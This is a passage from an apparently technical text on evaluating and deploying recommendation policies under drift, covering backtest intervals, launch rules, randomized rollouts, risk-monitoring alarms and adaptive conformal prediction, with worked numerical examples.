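In the drifting advertising example, suppose the analyst fits a straight line to the first nine blocks of 1,000 visits and forecasts the tenth. The forecast has a standard error of 0.019, and the tenth block's own estimate has one of 0.015. A correct 95% interval for the true value would contain the estimate only about 87% of the time. For the backtest, the analyst should therefore use a wider interval, with a half-width of

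$$1.96\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2},$$

where s is the forecast's standard error and τ is the target's. Here the half-width increases from 0.037 to 0.047.

This correction makes the test fair but less able to detect a bad forecast. Suppose a forecast is biased by twice its standard error, so its ordinary intervals cover the true value only 48% of the time. If τ is three times s, the widened intervals still contain about 90% of the estimates, and the method looks almost sound. Longer hidden periods reduce the noise in these estimates. Backtesting the current policy also helps, because its weights are all 1, but the two policies' values may drift differently.

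Overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Suppose an analyst makes 52 weekly forecasts, each 12 weeks ahead. Neighbouring forecasts share 11 of their 12 weeks, so one unusual week can distort 12 of them. If the value takes an independent random step each week, the average of the 52 errors is about as informative as the average of four or five independent errors. The temperature study used ten-year test periods that started five years apart, and treated the spread of their results as a check of robustness, not as variation between independent samples.

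### What twenty successes prove

Suppose that 20 independent intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% all contain their targets. This would happen with probability 0.9^20, or 0.12, if the method's true coverage were 90%, compared with 0.36 if it were 95%. From the perfect record, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least 86%.

It takes 59 forecasts without a miss to show, with the same confidence, that coverage is at least 95%. If each forecast covers three months and none overlap, collecting them takes almost 15 years. A few misses are also weak evidence against a method, since one with exactly 95% coverage has an 8% chance of missing at least three times in 20 forecasts.

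A perfect record is even less convincing when the analyst has compared several methods. Suppose an analyst backtests ten methods, each with a true coverage of 90%, and their results are independent. The probability that at least one covers all 20 targets is 73%. The analyst therefore needs to test the chosen method on a period that wasn't used to choose it, preferably the most recent one. If the analyst changes the method after seeing those results, that period no longer provides an independent test.

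Backtests also cover only the kinds of change that occurred in the logs. If the logs contain no sudden jump, a backtest cannot show how the method would handle one.

### A narrow interval in the wrong place

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) show in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* that a precise-looking estimate can be wrong even without drift. They estimated the click rate of one of the fashion site ZOZOTOWN's own policies from about 10,000 displays of recommended products. A reward model without importance weights gave a 95% interval from 0.00438 to 0.00474, but the policy's actual rate was 0.00420. The importance-weighted intervals contained the actual rate but were about 20 times as wide.

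The true value in this test is also uncertain. If it came from about 10,000 displays, its standard error would be about 0.0006, more than three times the distance between the true value and the interval. The wide intervals were also not very informative, since their width of 0.008 was almost twice the click rate.

Tests where the true value is known exactly give stronger evidence. On a forest classification dataset, the reward model's interval ran from 0.679 to 0.688, but the true value was 0.729. In simulated logs, the model's error stayed at about 0.10 as the sample grew from 500 to 50,000, while its interval was only about 0.017 wide. Lee and colleagues attribute such errors to a misspecified reward model and limited overlap between the policies. An interval that measures only sampling noise leaves out bias from any source, including a wrong reward model, a wrong trend or ignoring drift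 altogether.

One study proposes a series of checks for systems that choose messages for users. The operator checks whether improving a quick reward, such as same-day activity, also improves the outcome that matters, such as a purchase weeks later. The operator also checks whether personalization is necessary, whether the reward gives enough signal to learn from, whether the intervals are sound, and how long the outcomes take to arrive. A candidate policy that passes these checks is ready only for a live test.

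The quick reward failed its check in a real marketplace. Users who were more active on the same day tended to buy more later, but messages with more same-day activity tended to have fewer later purchases, with a correlation of about −0.8 across the five messages. A policy trained on same-day activity would have favoured the messages that led to the fewest purchases. Five messages are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the negative sign was enough reason to stop using that reward.

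### Comparing the two policies

To decide whether to launch a new policy, the analyst needs bounds for both the new and current policies at the same future time. Suppose the new policy's forecast for December is between 0.30 and 0.34 clicks per visit, and the current policy earned 0.25 in November. The new policy may look better only because people click more in December. If the current policy's forecast for December is between 0.29 and 0.33, the intervals overlap and the evidence does not justify a change.

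The operator can follow SPIN's rule, which is to deploy the new policy only if the lower bound on its value is above the upper bound on the current policy's value. The rule limits the chance of deploying a worse policy only if the assumption about drift is correct for both policies. If the intervals overlap, the operator keeps the current policy because the data do not support a change, though one policy may still be better than the other.

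The operator can also keep collecting data under the current policy. In what Karampatziakis and colleagues call *gated deployment*, the new policy replaces the current one only once a confidence sequence shows that the new one is better, so nobody is exposed to it before then. But their method assumes a stationary environment. With drift, a policy could pass because it was better earlier, even if it no longer is.

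*The Certification Exponent* (2026) gives a lower bound on the data any such test needs. A test that has at most a 5% chance of approving a policy that is no better, but always approves a better one eventually, needs at least ln(20)/D visits on average, where D is the KL divergence per visit between the real logs and the most similar logs that a policy with no advantage could produce. In the stationary advertising example, D is about 0.023, so the lower bound is about 130 visits. When episodes are long and the logging policy depends on the history, the required number of episodes can grow exponentially with episode length.

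### A small randomized launch

If the intervals overlap, the operator can send a small random share of visits to the new policy. Both policies then run in the same environment at the same time, so the comparison does not depend on extrapolating an old trend.

At the end of the drifting advertising example, the new policy is worth 0.06 clicks per visit and the old one 0.09. Suppose these values stay constant for a while and 5% of visits get the new policy. An ordinary comparison of click rates then needs about 10,600 visits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. About 530 of those visits get the new policy, and the site loses about 16 clicks. A full launch over the same period would lose about 320 clicks.

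The comparison can be much more efficient if it uses the recorded action probabilities. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that visits on which both policies would choose the same action add noise but no information about the difference. Jeunen treats the two policies and the random assignment as one combined logging policy and weights each outcome by

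$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)}{p\,\pi(a\mid x)+(1-p)\,\pi'(a\mid x)},$$

where π is the new policy, π′ is the old one, and p is the share of visits that get the new one. After subtracting the best constant from the outcomes, the variance is never higher than in the ordinary comparison, and is usually lower if the policies sometimes choose the same actions.

In the advertising example, this method needs about 1,000 visits instead of 10,600, mostly because the old policy already shows B on 20% of visits. About 1,100 fresh visits under the old policy would be enough without a launch. A launch is more useful if the old policy rarely takes the new policy's actions, or if the new policy could affect visitors in ways that the recorded actions do not capture.

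A small launch may not show how the environment will respond to a full one. In the earlier example of active drift, A's click rate is always 0.1, and B's is 0.4 − 0.4p, where p is now the share of all visits on which the site shows B. The old policy shows B on 20% of visits and the new one on 80%. The table gives the clicks per visit at different stages.

| Visits under the new policy | B's click rate | New policy | Old policy | Whole site |
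|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.308 | 0.266 | 0.142 | 0.148 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| 100% | 0.080 | 0.084 | – | 0.084 |

The new policy is still ahead at 50%, but a full launch makes the site worse than it was under the old policy, when the click rate was 0.144. Comparing only the two groups at each stage would hide this problem, but the fall in the new policy's own click rate from 0.266 to 0.180 is a warning sign. If visitors respond slowly, each stage must last long enough for the effect to appear. Where possible, the operator can instead launch the policy fully in a few separate cities or sites.

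### Monitoring after the launch

Fresh data describe the launch period, but the environment can still change afterwards. The operator therefore needs to choose, before the launch, a rule for when to return to the old policy.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a suitable alarm for prediction models. It tracks a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the reward. From data collected before deployment, the operator computes an upper bound U on the expected loss. During deployment, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound L_t on the average expected loss so far. The alarm goes off when

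$$L_t>U+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. If U fails with probability at most δ₁ and the confidence sequence with probability at most δ₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This holds even if the environment keeps drifting, provided that the outcomes are independent. The operator can also use a fixed threshold, such as the lowest value that the forecast promised.

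Repeating an ordinary test does not give this protection. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly checked a standard bound with a 10% error rate as the sample grew to 1,000 observations. The chance of at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10%, but it stayed within 10% when they used a betting-based confidence sequence.

A running average can react slowly to a recent change. Suppose a policy earns 0.30 clicks per visit for 10,000 visits, then suddenly drops to 0.10, and the operator wants to revert if its value falls below 0.25. Even without sampling error, the running average stays above 0.25 for another 3,300 visits. If the old policy would have earned 0.25, the site loses about 500 clicks in that time.

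*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the expected loss has stayed below the threshold at every step. As in a confidence sequence, a gambler starts with one dollar, but here the gambler bets that losses will exceed the threshold. The alarm goes off when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ dollars, which limits the chance of a false alarm to δ.

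Suppose δ is 0.05 and the gambler places the best bet for the new click rate from the moment of the drop. After a drop to 0.10, the alarm goes off in about 41 visits, with about 6 clicks lost. After a drop to 0.22, it goes off in about 1,200 visits, with about 36 clicks lost. The smaller drop loses more clicks before detection because it takes much longer to detect.

Real delays are longer because the operator does not know when the drop will happen or how large it will be. If the gambler had made the bet for the larger drop on 100 visits before the drop, those losing bets would typically add 200 visits to the delay. Timans and colleagues reduce this problem by betting nothing while average losses are below the threshold. In their experiments, a plain running average raised too many false alarms, while the betting methods kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to react.

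Delayed outcomes add to the harm. If a purchase takes 30 days to appear in the records, a site with 1,000 visits a day serves 30,000 visits before the first complete results arrive. A policy that loses 0.03 purchases per visit would have lost 900 purchases by then. Starting with 5% of the traffic would reduce the loss to 45 purchases, but the operator would collect evidence more slowly.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true outcomes with predicted ones when true outcomes are scarce or expensive. The true outcomes correct the predictions' average error, much as in a doubly robust estimate. In the paper's experiments, this method raised alarms sooner, with the same kind of limit on false alarms.

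An alarm shows that the new policy is doing worse than expected, but not that the old one would do better. A poor season may have reduced the value of both. Keeping a small random share of visits on the old policy lets the operator compare the two under current conditions. Reverting to the old policy may also fail to undo active drift. For example, a robot's worn motor stays worn after the robot goes back to walking.

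### Adjusting intervals as results arrive

An operator who forecasts a running policy's results every day can adjust the intervals after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès introduced a simple way to do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the rate that the method uses to set the interval in round t. The error err_t is 1 if the interval misses and 0 otherwise. The update is

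$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where γ is the step size. With α and γ both equal to 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0475 and a success raises it by 0.0025. Starting from 0.05, two misses in a row take α_t below zero. The method then reports the whole range of outcomes for about 18 rounds.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If α_t is below 0, the interval contains everything and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it is above 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ, which gives

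$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

for any sequence of outcomes. With a step of 0.05, an initial α of 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the right-hand side is (0.95 + 0.05)/50 = 0.02. The average miss rate is therefore between 3% and 7%, however the environment drifts. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit after 1,000 rounds is 0.19.

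This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the method needs an outcome after every round and guarantees only an average over many rounds. A launch decision is a single round, and its interval could be one of the 30 to 70 in 1,000 that the guarantee allows to miss. Collecting 1,000 daily outcomes would also take almost three years.

An analyst can run the method on a series of past values, since the logs supply an estimate for each period. The guarantee then applies to those noisy estimates, and only for the periods the logs cover.

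Longer horizons weaken the guarantee because each outcome arrives later. El Halabi and Brandt show that, with a delay of ten rounds, the method behaves like ten separate sequences, each updated every tenth round. With the settings above, the limit after 1,000 rounds rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

They also find that the effect of a delay depends mainly on its length relative to how long forecast errors stay correlated. If each error keeps 95% of the previous one, errors ten rounds apart still have a correlation of 0.60, so an old error remains informative. If each keeps only 60%, the correlation is below 0.01. In simulations, this comparison explained performance well for errors of this kind, but less well when the size of the errors varied over time or conditions switched between regimes.

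Gibbs and Candès later addressed the choice of step size by running several step sizes in parallel and combining them. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) explains that the best step size depends on how fast the environment changes, which the operator does not know. Under smoothness conditions, the combined method controls coverage over shorter stretches of a chosen length, but it adds some bias to the long-run rate.

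A tight long-run guarantee makes intervals less accurate when nothing is drifting. Over 1,000 independent rounds, perfect 95% intervals miss 50 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. A method that must stay closer to 50 has to deliberately make some intervals too wide or too narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that this loss of accuracy becomes significant when the permitted error in the average miss rate shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. If the permitted error shrinks more slowly, one method can keep the long-run guarantee under arbitrary drift and still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor.
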